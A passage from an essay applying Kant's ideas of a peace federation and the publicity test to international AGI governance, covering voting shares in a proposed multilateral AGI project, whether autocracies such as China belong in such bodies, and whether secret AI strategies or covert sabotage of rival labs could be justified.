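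Voting power would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for all countries in good standing and sell the remaining 23% to other countries, companies and individuals, though only countries could vote. A simple majority would settle most questions. Major questions, including the basic limits on the AI's instructions, the release of models, amendments to the treaty and the enforcement of its rules, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

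### Does a 52% share restrain the strongest member?

By design, the United States alone could win every vote on ordinary decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a plan that gives other countries influence over a few decisions while "letting the US call the shots day to day". Forethought expects Washington to refuse a plan that gives it much less control, and the likely alternative is an American project in which other countries have no vote.

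The restraint on major decisions depends on details that the draft treaty gets wrong. It drops the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree and requires only two-thirds of the votes. It also does not specify whether shares without voting rights count towards the total. If they do not, the American share of the votes rises with every share that a company buys.

| Who buys the 23% on sale | Votes of the US alone | Votes of the US and the other founders |
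|---|---|---|
| Only countries | 52% | 67% |
| Half countries, half companies | 58.8% | 75.7% |
| Only companies | 67.5% | 87% |

In the last row, the United States has more than two-thirds of the votes and could amend the treaty by itself. Restoring the founders' vote would fix this, since the United States would then need the support of at least five of the other eight founders. A cap on votes would also help. Enforcement is a harder problem. It counts as a major decision, which any member with more than a third of the votes can block, so the United States could always block enforcement against itself.

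A footnote to the note on world government gives a simple model of why a project is safer with more governments. If the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of being someone who would try to turn the project into an autocracy, and four such leaders would have to collude, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The calculation assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent, although similar politicians often come to power in several countries at once. It also assumes that all four would have to agree. Where a simple majority decides, one leader is enough, and the chance is still 20%.

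The original Intelsat looks more reassuring. According to Forethought, the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5% from other members, which the United States could not get without some European support. For a few of these, such as budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. The permanent agreements that replaced the interim ones in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

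Washington accepted this because everyone expected its technical lead to shrink, and because it needed other countries to accept ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. Allies have leverage over AI too, for example through Dutch chip-making machines. But that leverage may end once the United States owns enough chips to build AGI, and Forethought acknowledges that a country whose dominance is growing may be less willing to trade away future influence.

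*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) gives a historical reason to worry. Roosevelt promised Churchill in writing that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war. Once the bomb worked, Congress passed the McMahon Act of 1946, which cut Britain off, and the British had to build their own bomb at great expense. A formal treaty is stronger than those wartime agreements, but a later act of Congress can still override it in American courts.

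Bostrom would rather leave AGI to companies whose shares people and governments everywhere can buy, because the US Constitution protects private property, including foreigners' property, more firmly than it protects treaties. This protection might discourage an ordinary nationalisation, but it would do little to stop a government that already controlled a superintelligence, because that government would have no more reason to obey its own courts than to obey its allies.

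### Safeguards against growth

An expiry date is the simplest safeguard, but its record is mixed. The coal and steel treaty expired in 2002 after fifty years, but by then the European Union had taken over its work. In 2004 the Security Council gave the committee that oversees resolution 1540 a two-year mandate, but the current mandate runs until 2032. Intelsat's interim terms led to a fairer treaty, although it took effect almost four years after negotiations began.

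In the AGI version, permanent arrangements would have to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. If an intelligence explosion took one year, talks on those arrangements could begin after the strongest member had stopped needing anyone's agreement. A date before AGI would work better, perhaps when AI reached some agreed lower level of ability, because the other founders would still have something the strongest member needed. The treaty should also settle who controls the models if the talks fail, because a member that gains from failure has no reason to negotiate.

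**A right to leave** protects members of an inspectorate. A government that objects to new powers can withdraw, and the threat of withdrawal discourages officials from claiming them. The same right could be dangerous in a body that builds AI. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, so an American withdrawal could amount to taking over the project, while the smaller members could leave only with what was on their own soil. A treaty could require a departing state to give up its copies of the models, as MIRI's draft requires for chips, but the remaining members would need a way to enforce this.

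Shared custody is meant to let the founders stop the project if they need to. Forethought's design divides the encrypted model weights among the founders, so that unlocking them takes the agreement of two-thirds, and gives each founder's leaders access to kill switches in the data centres. Bostrom describes a version in which several countries regularly send signed messages and the machines run only while enough messages arrive. With nine founders and a minimum of four messages, any six could stop the project by withholding theirs, but no single government could extract concessions by threatening to do so alone.

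Unlike voting rules, these measures could restrain a member that has already decided to ignore the votes. But chips currently have to decrypt a model to run it, so whoever controls the building might copy the weights. They might also disconnect the switch. Shared custody therefore works best when the machines are spread among several countries. A footnote to the proposal also concedes that the United States might not accept kill switches at all, and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

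Separating inspection from punishment has the best record. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain invaded that month anyway, but the agency never adopted their claims about Iraq's weapons, and it turned out to be right. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) applies a similar idea inside a single American project. She recommends that different people estimate and manage the risks, and that Congress create an expert board with binding power over decisions such as whether to train a new model.

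The Intelsat for AGI plan would have one organisation build the most powerful AI, approve or refuse other countries' large training runs, decide which countries were in good standing and cut off trade with the rest, so it would be judging its own competitors. A separate agency could approve training runs and rule on who was in good standing. Countries outside the project, including China, could have seats on that agency without gaining access to the project's models.

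## Can a Kantian federation for AI include states that are not republics?

If China had a seat on such an agency, one member would not be a republic in Kant's sense, because a single party controls both the making and the execution of Chinese law. Kant never settles whether his federation could admit such a state. He wants every state to become a republic, but he asks only for a federation of "free states" (8:354) and does not explain which states count as free. He also forbids forcible interference, so outsiders may not force a despotic state to become a republic in order to admit it.

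Kant argues that a badly governed people harms itself without injuring its neighbours. Its bad example may shock them, but it can also serve as a warning (8:346). He allows outsiders to take sides only when a state has split into two parts that each claim the whole, because it is then in anarchy. Before a conflict reaches that point, he thinks, intervention would make every state's independence insecure.

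### What "free states" might mean

Kleingeld points out that "free" in Kant's "federation of free states" could describe a state under no binding international law, or a state with rightful freedom like that of citizens in a republic. Because of this ambiguity, scholars have long disagreed about which states may join.

The American political scientist Michael Doyle thinks Kant's federation includes only republics. From 1983 onwards he argued that liberal democracies almost never fight one another, although they often fight other states, and he credited Kant with foreseeing an "ever-expanding separate peace" among them. In *Kantian perspectives on democratic peace*, Cavallar (2001) attributes the same view of the federation to Bruce Russett, Francis Fukuyama and Fernando Tesón. Caranti rejects this view but says it dominates the scholarship.

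Cavallar, John MacMillan and Pierre Laberge think that any independent state may join. Cavallar notes that Kant lists freedom as only one principle of a republic, beside equality and common legislation, so a careful writer who meant republics would have written "republican states" rather than "free states". Kant's own model for the league also included monarchies. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he recalls an assembly at The Hague in the early eighteenth century, where ministers of royal courts and of small republics complained of attacks they had suffered.

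The passage that best supports Doyle describes a league growing around an enlightened republic (8:356), but Kant does not say whether the states that join must also be republics. On Kleingeld's reading, a republic can start the league and despotic states can join before they reform.

Kant's argument that citizens are slow to start wars they must fight and pay for (8:351) also fits badly with a separate peace. Cavallar observes that citizens bear the same burdens whether the enemy is a republic or a despot, so by this argument republics should be slow to fight anyone. Doyle's finding that democracies are peaceful only towards one another may be true, but it needs an explanation that Kant did not give. *Kantian Peace and Liberal Peace* (Caranti 2016) argues that Kant's model is a better guide to peace than Doyle's.

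Cavallar's best argument is that a league of republics that left out despotic states would give their rulers a permanent excuse to postpone reform. Kant allowed a threatened state to postpone reform, and he accepted that a people with scattered territories among powerful rivals, like the Prussians, might believe that only a monarchy could preserve it. Cavallar quotes the political scientist Andrew Hurrell, who writes that a federation that never becomes universal would "merely" rearrange "the units within the international anarchy".

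The open reading therefore has more support in the text, and it is compatible with a league that begins around a republic. But it does not make every government acceptable. Cavallar suggests a regime that denies part of its population any legal standing, as Hitler's did, has returned to a state of nature with its own people and lost its claim to be treated as a state. He admits that this goes beyond what Kant wrote and thinks it would exclude very few governments.

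The open reading also applies only to a league. Kleingeld thinks Kant's final goal, a state of states, presupposes that all its members have become republics and that their citizens want to submit to it. In a league, a despotic government can promise to bring its disputes to a mediator without making laws for anyone abroad, but in a state of states it would help make laws for the citizens of every other member.

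### Rawls's decent peoples

Rawls's society of peoples can include peoples that are not liberal democracies if they are what he calls "decent". A decent people does not attack others. Its laws secure basic human rights, such as freedom from slavery and protection from mass killing, and its judges sincerely believe those laws serve a common good. It need not hold competitive elections, but its government must consult the groups that make up society and answer their objections.

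Rawls imagined a Muslim country, Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold the highest offices but people of other faiths may practise their religion and serve in the army. He thought liberal peoples should treat such a country as an equal, without sanctions or pressure to become liberal, because a people is more likely to reform itself if others respect it. This resembles Kant's hope that peace abroad will make reform at home easier.

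Rawls places "outlaw states", which attack others or violate human rights, outside the society of peoples. He puts governments that respect human rights but give their people no real part in political decisions in a separate category. China would have trouble meeting his standard for a decent people because of its mass detention of Uyghurs and its treatment of dissidents. His test may be reasonable for a society of mutual respect, but it is a poor guide to which states to approach about a dangerous technology, because it could exclude a state whose cooperation matters most. Cavallar, who uses Rawls's categories, would admit despotic states that rule in a republican spirit, as Kant thought Frederick II had partly done. It is unclear whether China would meet that standard.

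### The case for a coalition of democracies

MacAskill and Hadshar argue in their Forethought note that, if the first project to build AGI might become a world government, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to govern it than for all countries to do so. They hold this conclusion weakly, and claim only that the possibility of a world government is a reason to prefer a coalition, though other considerations might outweigh it.

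The least controversial argument against governance by all countries is practical, since the United States would have to give up a great deal of power. Pressing for it could lead the country to abandon any joint project and build AGI alone, which would leave fewer people with any check on the result.

They also argue that including everyone would add fairly little moral diversity, meaning the range of values that would influence the long-term future. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while moving from several hundred million to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. They add that most beings who matter morally, such as future people and animals, would have no representation under either arrangement.

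The comparison shows why a coalition is far better than a dictator, but it is much less persuasive as a reason to stop there. The nine founding members in Forethought's proposal have about 750 million inhabitants, so roughly nine in ten people would live outside the project. For Kant, a person is free when he obeys only laws to which he could have given his consent (8:350). If people in Nigeria or Brazil lived under decisions made by the nine, the variety of opinion among the decision-makers would not make them much freer.

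Democracy within the member states may also protect outsiders less than Doyle's work suggests. Kleingeld notes that citizens of a very powerful democracy may conclude that a war against a weaker state would serve their interests. Caranti adds that citizens who hire professionals to fight for them have less reason to vote against a war. Both points would apply to a coalition with a decisive strategic advantage, which could defeat anyone and leave the fighting to machines, so Kant's reason for trusting republics would be at its weakest there.

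### What the survey shows

The Forethought note's most controversial argument is that including everyone could make authoritarian rule more likely. MacAskill and Hadshar cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents said that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project.

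The survey is probably the Pew Research Center's from 2023, which asked about both forms of rule in 24 countries. It covered places such as India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden, all of which hold elections, but not China or Russia. If this is the right survey, the 64% does not measure public opinion under the governments that a coalition of democracies would most want to keep out. It mostly suggests that many voters in large democracies outside the rich world like the idea of a strong leader.

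An average for 24 countries also depends on how it is weighted. India has about two-fifths of their combined population, so Indian opinion strongly affects the result if every person counts equally, but matters no more than Swedish opinion if every country does. The answers may not express a settled preference for dictatorship either, because the same respondent can approve of both a strong leader and an elected parliament. In a country with a paralysed legislature, respondents may take "strong leader" to mean someone who gets things done.

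Even if the 64% figure is accurate, it would matter mainly for a world electorate of individual voters, whereas international organisations give votes to governments. If China joined an AGI project, its delegate would follow instructions from the party leadership, whatever ordinary Chinese people thought. That is a better reason to refuse China a vote over the AI than any survey result, and it applies equally to an autocracy whose people would prefer democracy.

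If nearly a third of people even in the likely member countries would welcome rule by a strong leader or the military, an international project would need protection against its own members. Forethought's design is meant to provide some by spreading control among several governments.

### The case for including autocracies

An agreement to limit dangerous AI needs the states that can build it. Companies in China train some of the most capable models, so a league without China would leave much of the danger outside its rules. As an invented example, suppose five projects each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, and common rules would reduce each chance to 1%. The chance of at least one disaster would be about 5% if all five followed the rules, and about 14% if one did not.

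| Arrangement | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| No project follows the rules | 41% |
| Four follow the rules and one does not | 14% |
| All five follow the rules | 5% |

A league without the fifth project would still help a great deal, but the outsider would account for most of the remaining danger. The table understates this danger because it assumes that the outsider never gains from its rivals' caution. If the outsider overtook the members, they would have a reason to abandon their own rules.

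Arms control shows that hostile governments can make such agreements, even when one of them is a despotism. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, with each country's inspectors watching at sites in the other.

The same Soviet government that destroyed missiles under inspection cheated on biological weapons. It joined the convention that bans them, which took effect in 1975 and had no inspectors, but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme until the Soviet Union collapsed. For AI, this makes verification at least as important as the other side's form of government. That is discouraging, because an inspector can count missiles much more easily than he can tell what a cluster of chips is computing.

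Democracies withdraw from agreements too, though more openly. The United States gave the required notice and left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2018 it abandoned the nuclear agreement with Iran while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying with its nuclear limits. Given this history, Chinese officials would want to know how an AI agreement could survive an American election.

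### Do autocracies keep agreements?

Researchers have mostly studied this question through military alliances, since a war quickly shows whether an ally keeps its promise. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) found that non-democracies were more likely than democracies to violate their alliance treaties, and major powers more likely than minor ones. Her findings give reason to worry that either the United States or China would break an agreement between them, and more reason to worry about China.

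Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch (2004) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*. They argued that voting produces shifting majorities, so a later majority may not want to keep a democracy's earlier promises. Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel (2009) tested a related idea in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*. They found that autocracies became more likely to end an alliance early when a new leader relied on different groups of supporters from his predecessor, while the same change made little difference in democracies. This is evidence against the fear that elections make promises worthless, at least for alliances, whose terms legislatures and officials help to preserve.

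Beth Simmons's *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) examined whether governments kept a promise to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Governments with a strong rule of law kept it more often. After accounting for the rule of law, democracies were no more likely to keep it than other governments. Kant might have expected this, because he defines a republic by how its rulers use power and thinks a democracy can be despotic.

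Autocracies also differ in how much they cooperate with other states. Mattes and Rodríguez (2014) found in *Autocracies and International Cooperation* that single-party regimes cooperate more than military regimes or personal dictatorships do. They argue that a ruling party can hold its leader to account, and that its decisions are easier for foreigners to follow. China is a single-party state, but it abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and this advantage may shrink as one man gains more power.

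These studies support some extra caution towards autocracies, but not dismissing their promises altogether. The promises they examine are hard to break in secret. An ally cannot hide a failure to send troops, but a government might train a forbidden AI system for months before anybody noticed. A free press and disaffected employees make it harder for a democracy to keep such a secret for long, which may matter more for an AI agreement than for an alliance.

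### The US–China dialogue as a first step

In September 2026 the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, announced a dialogue that looks a little like the beginning of Kant's congress. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that they agreed to it after President Trump met President Xi. Washington also announced a channel for AI incidents, and the next exchange was due by November. China's statement described the talks simply as an AI dialogue.

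Earlier talks between the United States and China give some reason for caution. Officials from the two countries held their first government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but did not hold a second before the Biden administration left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but this was a statement of principle with nothing to inspect.

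Unlike a dialogue between two governments, Kant's congress is a standing institution that other states may join and where a member can submit its dispute to mediators or arbitrators. China, Russia and the United States belong to the UN, so they are automatically parties to the statute of the International Court of Justice, but none of them accepts the court's general jurisdiction over its disputes. Diehl (2025), in *Kant's Treatise on Peace as a Draft for an International Peace Order*, overstates this by writing that they do not recognise any international court. The United States fits Kant's idea of a republic far better than the other two, yet it also rejects that jurisdiction, so a republican constitution evidently does not make a great power willing to accept a judge.

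A body with only two members can be useful even without an arbitrator. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where each could privately question the other about compliance with their arms agreements. The next year American officials suspected that the Soviets were digging extra missile silos. The Soviets explained that these were underground command posts, and American analysts eventually agreed. In the 1980s the Americans also complained about a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Soviet officials denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. An AI dialogue could serve a similar purpose if officials met regularly and each side had to answer questions about suspicious training runs. It would become more like Kant's congress if the two governments admitted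 other states or let neutral experts examine the evidence.

### China's proposed organisation

China has also proposed a body that any state could join. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, called for a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI might become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China offered to host the organisation's headquarters in Shanghai. An American official later told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Xi Jinping then promoted the proposed organisation again at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that autumn.

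China's proposed membership rule would be close to the open reading of Kant, but the proposal's stated purpose was different. It emphasised sharing the technology with poorer countries and coordinating standards much more than settling disputes between the strongest developers. The offer may appeal to governments that Forethought's plan would promise benefits but give no seat among the founders. But an organisation based in Shanghai and sponsored mainly by China would raise the same doubts about a dominant member as a project in which the United States had most of the votes.

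A likely danger is that a democratic coalition and a Chinese-sponsored organisation both grow, with different standards and members. Cavallar cites Daniele Archibugi's warning that two opposing federations make any conflict more dangerous, as in the Cold War. Each side would still judge its own disputes with the other, and would have more allies to draw into them.

### A seat in a league and a vote over AI

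The arguments for admitting autocracies and for excluding them mostly concern different institutions, and a despotic government would gain very different things from a seat in each.

| Institution | What members decide | What a despotic member could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Congress for settling disputes | Whether to accept mediation or a ruling | A hearing for its complaints |
| Inspectorate | Which sites to visit and what findings to publish | Delay of findings against itself, and knowledge of foreign sites |
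| Body that holds the most capable AI | What the AI may do, and to whom | A share of power over people who cannot remove it |

A congress should be open to every state with advanced AI, including any that fails Rawls's test of decency. Excluding a despot does not free his subjects, and it removes one way to learn what he is building. An inspectorate can also include him if no member can block findings about itself. In return, he would have to let foreign inspectors into his laboratories, which is a larger concession for a secretive government than for an open one.

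MacAskill and Hadshar would be reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power over the most capable AI. Kant's idea of a republic supports this reluctance, because a ruler who answers to nobody at home would impose his private will on decisions for the whole world.

But the same principle creates a problem for a coalition of democracies, because people outside it would also live under decisions by officials they could not remove. Excluding autocrats from a vote therefore does not give the coalition a right to govern the autocrats' subjects. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest benefits and credible reassurances for countries outside the project, partly because frightened governments might steal the model, cut corners on safety or attack. A reassurance would be more credible if the outsiders could help enforce it. For example, the members might let a group of outside states halt any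 use of the AI against those states, but not direct the AI. An autocracy could abuse even that power by threatening to halt useful work until it received a favour, so a halt should require several states to act together.

The coalition would also need a way to decide which states count as republics, and a founder might stop being one. The European Union requires its members to be democracies and can suspend the vote of a state that seriously violates its values. It began proceedings against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018. The decisive step needs the agreement of every other government. Poland and Hungary promised to protect each other, and neither lost its vote. Under Forethought's plan, the same problem could arise with the United States, and the other founders would find its vote much harder to suspend.

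## Do secret AI strategies fail Kant's test of publicity?

A government can sign an AI agreement and attend every meeting while following a plan that it hides from the other members. Under Kant's publicity principle, we can test such a plan by imagining what would happen if its makers announced it. Several secret AI strategies fail this test, but the test works badly against a power so strong that it doesn't need secrecy.

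### The two formulas

In the appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant argues that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim, the rule behind it, is "incompatible with publicity" (8:381). Suppose a man's rule is to borrow money whenever he needs it, without meaning to repay it. If he told lenders this, nobody would lend to him, so he can follow the rule only while he hides it. Kant reasons that if admitting my rule would provoke everyone's resistance, the only explanation is that the rule threatens everyone with injustice.

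Kant's test doesn't require anyone to publish anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), it applies only to the rule behind an action, not to the action itself or the person's actual motives, so it may leave room for some secrecy. Kant calls the test "only negative" because it can show that a rule is unjust but not that it is just.

In an affirmative formula, Kant then adds that rules "that require publicity (in order that they not miss their aim)" agree with both right and politics (8:386). A government guarantee of bank deposits is an example, because savers who have never heard of it will still empty their accounts in a panic. Kant reasons that if a policy works only once people stop distrusting it, it must suit the public's own ends. He leaves any further explanation for another occasion.

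### Kant's own cases between states

Kant applies the negative formula to three plans that a government might be tempted to follow (8:383–384).

| The plan | What would happen if the state announced it |
|---|---|
| Break a promise to another state whenever its own welfare is at stake | Other states would avoid it or unite against it |
| Join allies in attacking a neighbour that has grown formidable but has done no harm | The neighbour would strike first |
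| Annex a small state that separates two parts of its territory | Small states would form an alliance early, or other great powers would fight over the prize |

The attack on a growing neighbour bears most closely on AI, and Kant's reasoning about it has four steps.

1. The weaker states have a rule, which is to attack any neighbour that becomes strong enough to oppress them, without waiting for it to do so.
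2. Suppose they announce this rule before they act.
3. The stronger neighbour would not wait for the attack. It would strike first, or break up their alliance by setting the members against one another. Kant calls such an alliance "a feeble reed".
4. The weaker states wanted to be safe, and the announcement has brought the danger sooner. Their rule defeats its own purpose, so Kant concludes that it is unjust.

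The argument has a gap at the last step. The announcement fails because the neighbour is strong, and it isn't obvious why that makes the rule wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant never explains why a rule that defeats itself is unjust. He says only that the principle is, like an axiom, certain without proof (8:382).

### A power that has nothing to hide

Kant admits that a rule can pass the test of publicity and still be unjust, since "whoever has decisive authority need not make a secret of his maxims" (8:385).

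Kant argues that rebels have to hide their plans, but a ruler with irresistible power can say openly that he will kill the leaders of any revolt (8:382–383). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this would mean that the stronger a despot is, the more of his rules pass the publicity test. Likewise, a large state could announce a plan to annex a small one if it knew that nobody would help the small state.

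A state with a decisive strategic advantage in AI could announce to the whole world that it will shut down every foreign project that might catch up with its own, and the announcement would not hinder it. Kant remarks that great powers are never embarrassed by what ordinary people think of their rules, only by what other great powers think (8:375), and a state with a decisive advantage would have no equals.

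A world authority that controlled AI of this kind might publish its rules and broadcast its meetings, and people would be right to prefer this to secrecy. But its openness would be weak evidence that its rules were just. A small country that concealed its defences from the authority might look worse, although it would only be trying to survive.

Kant's treatment of rebellion suggests a partial remedy. He has the people test their rule before they establish a civil contract (8:382), when nobody yet has irresistible power. We can likewise ask whether a state or authority could have announced the rule it acts on in controlling AI while others were still able to refuse. Suppose Forethought's draft treaty for an international AGI project allowed the country hosting the data centres to seize the whole project once the AI is powerful enough. The other founders would not sign, so the rule fails the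 test even if nobody could resist it later.

This remedy goes beyond what Kant wrote, and it is harder to apply to a state that builds up a lead alone. Founders of a joint project can ask the question when they negotiate their treaty. A state acting alone may never have such an occasion, and by the time other governments think of asking, they may no longer be able to refuse.

### What kind of public does the test need?

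Kant calls the test an "experiment of pure reason, as it were", which suggests that a minister could perform it alone at his desk. Fang (2021), in *Kant’s Political Philosophy as ausübende Rechtslehre*, thinks this is misleading. He follows the Kant scholar Allen Wood, who holds that foreseeing resistance "a priori" means only using past experience to foresee it before acting. On this reading, a minister needs to know how people have reacted to similar plans.

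Fang concludes that the test presupposes an enlightened public, whose members can judge laws for themselves and have the courage to object. If nobody in a country has dared to criticise the police for thirty years, an official there could sincerely predict that a plan for AI surveillance would meet no resistance. He would have applied the test correctly, but the result would not show whether the plan was just. Kant's test therefore depends on the same enlightened public that Fang relies on to restrain a despot.

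Some scholars doubt that such a public could restrain a government that is not already a republic. According to Fang, Cavallar thinks that criticism, enlightenment and politics improve one another only under republican government. Fang replies that every ruler depends on people's belief in his legitimacy, and that enlightened people believe only in what has survived free examination. But a ruler with obedient machines might not need his subjects to believe in his legitimacy.

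The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead interprets the test as an appeal to an ideal, rational public. On this reading, a plan for AI domination fails even if every actual government is too weak to oppose it, because rational people would not accept it. This would solve the problem of superior power, but it fits poorly with Kant's examples, in which actual states arm themselves and form alliances. It would also make his warning at 8:385 unnecessary, since an ideal public does not become less critical when a ruler becomes stronger. Zilber (2016), in *Zum Geständnisse zu bringen*, finds it problematic to treat "public" as either a purely rational or a radically empirical concept.

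Another dispute concerns how specific the rule should be. If the police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, the mafia would hide, yet the raid may be just. In *The Publicity Principle* (1996), the philosopher David Luban points out that the more specific a rule is, the more likely it is that announcing it will defeat its purpose. The police can announce that they raid criminal gangs by surprise, under a judge's warrant, and keep the date secret. On this view, officials may hide the details of what they do if they can publicly defend the policy of hiding them.

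American agencies already work this way when they refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, under a rule that everyone can know and criticise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this practice with the view of the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought that secrecy can make an otherwise wrong action right and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret.

Officials can make almost any rule pass Kant's publicity test by stating it vaguely enough. "We do whatever national security requires" is easy to announce and would permit a massacre. Neither Kant nor anyone else has said exactly how general a rule should be. For AI, it is reasonable to require that officials be able to announce their aim, the kinds of people or projects they may act against, and who checks their decisions, while keeping dates, places and technical methods secret.

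Luban adds that the failure of an announced plan counts against it only if people have morally good reasons for thwarting it. A country facing conquest has such reasons, but the mafia does not. This condition helps close the gap in Kant's argument, but it makes the test more complicated because we must already know something about justice to apply it.

### Classified plans for AI supremacy

In July 2025 the White House published its plan for leading the world in AI, *America's AI Action Plan*, in which President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan consists largely of measures such as building data centres faster and exporting American AI to allies. Rivals may dislike the plan, but announcing it did not make it impossible to carry out, so it passes Kant's negative test.

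A government might instead plan to use its lead to disarm every other country. If it announced this early, its rivals would work faster, steal its models or attack its data centres. The plan therefore fails the test, even if somebody leaks it, because Kant judges whether the rule behind a plan could be announced without defeating the plan, not whether the plan is actually secret. A classified plan to protect AI laboratories from spies can pass, because citizens and foreign governments can know that the protection exists without knowing where the guards stand.

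Outsiders can't tell which kind of plan they are dealing with. President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, issued in October 2024, had a public text and a classified annex. Readers knew the annex existed, but they could not check whether it contained ordinary security measures or something they would have resisted. Some members of Congress can read classified documents, which gives Americans some protection. People in other countries, whose rights such a plan might affect most, have no representatives with that access.

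Luban thinks the best way to make officials write policies that could withstand exposure is to make exposure more likely. A California law on advanced AI, signed in September 2025, applies a similar idea to companies. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They may remove passages to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can then dispute the reasons for secrecy without seeing the removed text. A government could publish its own AI strategy in the same way.

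The second supplement to Kant's essay jokingly allows governments one "secret article", under which the maxims of philosophers about peace "should be consulted by states prepared for war" (8:368). Kant says that a secret article in a public treaty is a contradiction, but that a government may find it beneath its dignity to admit that it takes advice from its own subjects. It can consult philosophers without saying so by letting them speak freely and publicly. It has to listen to them, but it need not prefer their views to those of its lawyers (8:369). Kant had a personal reason for the joke, because in 1794 the king had reprimanded him for his writings on religion and he had promised to stop publishing on the subject.

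The people best placed to advise governments on AI are often the engineers who build the systems. If a government classified the leading projects, it could still consult these engineers in private, but they could no longer warn anyone else, and the government would lose the public discussion that Kant thought "enlightens the business of government". A government that wants to keep some AI work classified could reduce this loss by letting engineers speak openly about general dangers and by protecting them when they report broken rules.

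### Covert sabotage

Suppose a government decides to secretly damage a rival's AI systems whenever the rival seems likely to overtake it, and to deny having done so. If it announced this, the rival would disconnect its computers, search its staff for agents and perhaps attack first. The rule therefore fails for the same reason as the rule in Kant's example of attacking a growing neighbour. Kant condemns the denial elsewhere, listing "If you did it, deny it" among the three maxims of dishonest politicians (8:374). He also condemns a false politics that "invents evil aims which it attributes to others", or claims that they will probably become dominant, and treats this as a legal ground for undermining peaceful states (8:385).

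Iran's nuclear programme shows that sabotage can hasten the danger it is meant to prevent. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, destroyed centrifuges at Natanz. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially admitted it. In April 2021, days after an explosion at the same site that Iran blamed on Israel, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade than before. Still, nobody knows how far the programme would have advanced without the sabotage.

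Defenders of covert action can cite the police raid, and they might propose a more general rule that a state may secretly stop a rival from building a weapon that would let the rival dominate everyone. Colby (1989), in *Public Policy Secret Action*, argues that a democratic society must have some secrets even in peacetime, and that covert action in war must be self-defence and proportionate to the threat. These limits are sensible, but a government that sabotages a foreign laboratory decides for itself that the threat is real, whereas a judge can examine the police's warrant. If the government announced the general rule, it would also permit its rivals to sabotage its own laboratories.

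A different defence accepts that covert action is wrong but holds that a government may sometimes have to do it. Providence's *Covert Operations* (2018) draws from the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer the view that leaders who find an operation truly necessary should carry it out and then admit that they have committed a moral wrong. This is better than denial, and it differs from Kant's maxim of acting first and making excuses later (8:374) because these leaders would not claim that they had been right. But the victim learns of the rule too late to object, and a government that expects to confess may still sabotage the wrong project.

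Spying is easier to defend than sabotage. Fabre, in *Espionage Ethics and Law*, accepts even economic espionage if it protects collective security, but her book does not cover sabotage operations. Kant is stricter and mentions spies among the "diabolical arts" that states will carry over from war into peace (8:347). But a state that knows what AI its rival is building may have less reason to attack, which gives some reason to think Kant was too strict.

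Two cases from 2025 show how the test can distinguish between covert measures that look alike. In August, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips to learn whether smugglers were diverting them to China. The export controls are public law, and American courts can try smugglers. The measure passes the test because officials could announce that some shipments contain trackers without ruining the policy, and the announcement might even deter smuggling.

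A few weeks earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the chip company Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including ways to disable it remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. If a government required hidden kill switches in chips sold abroad, it could not announce the rule without losing the buyers, so the rule would fail. An American bill introduced in May 2025 would instead openly require exported chips to include a way to verify their location. Foreign customers would know about this feature, though they might buy fewer chips because of it.

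### An openly declared threat

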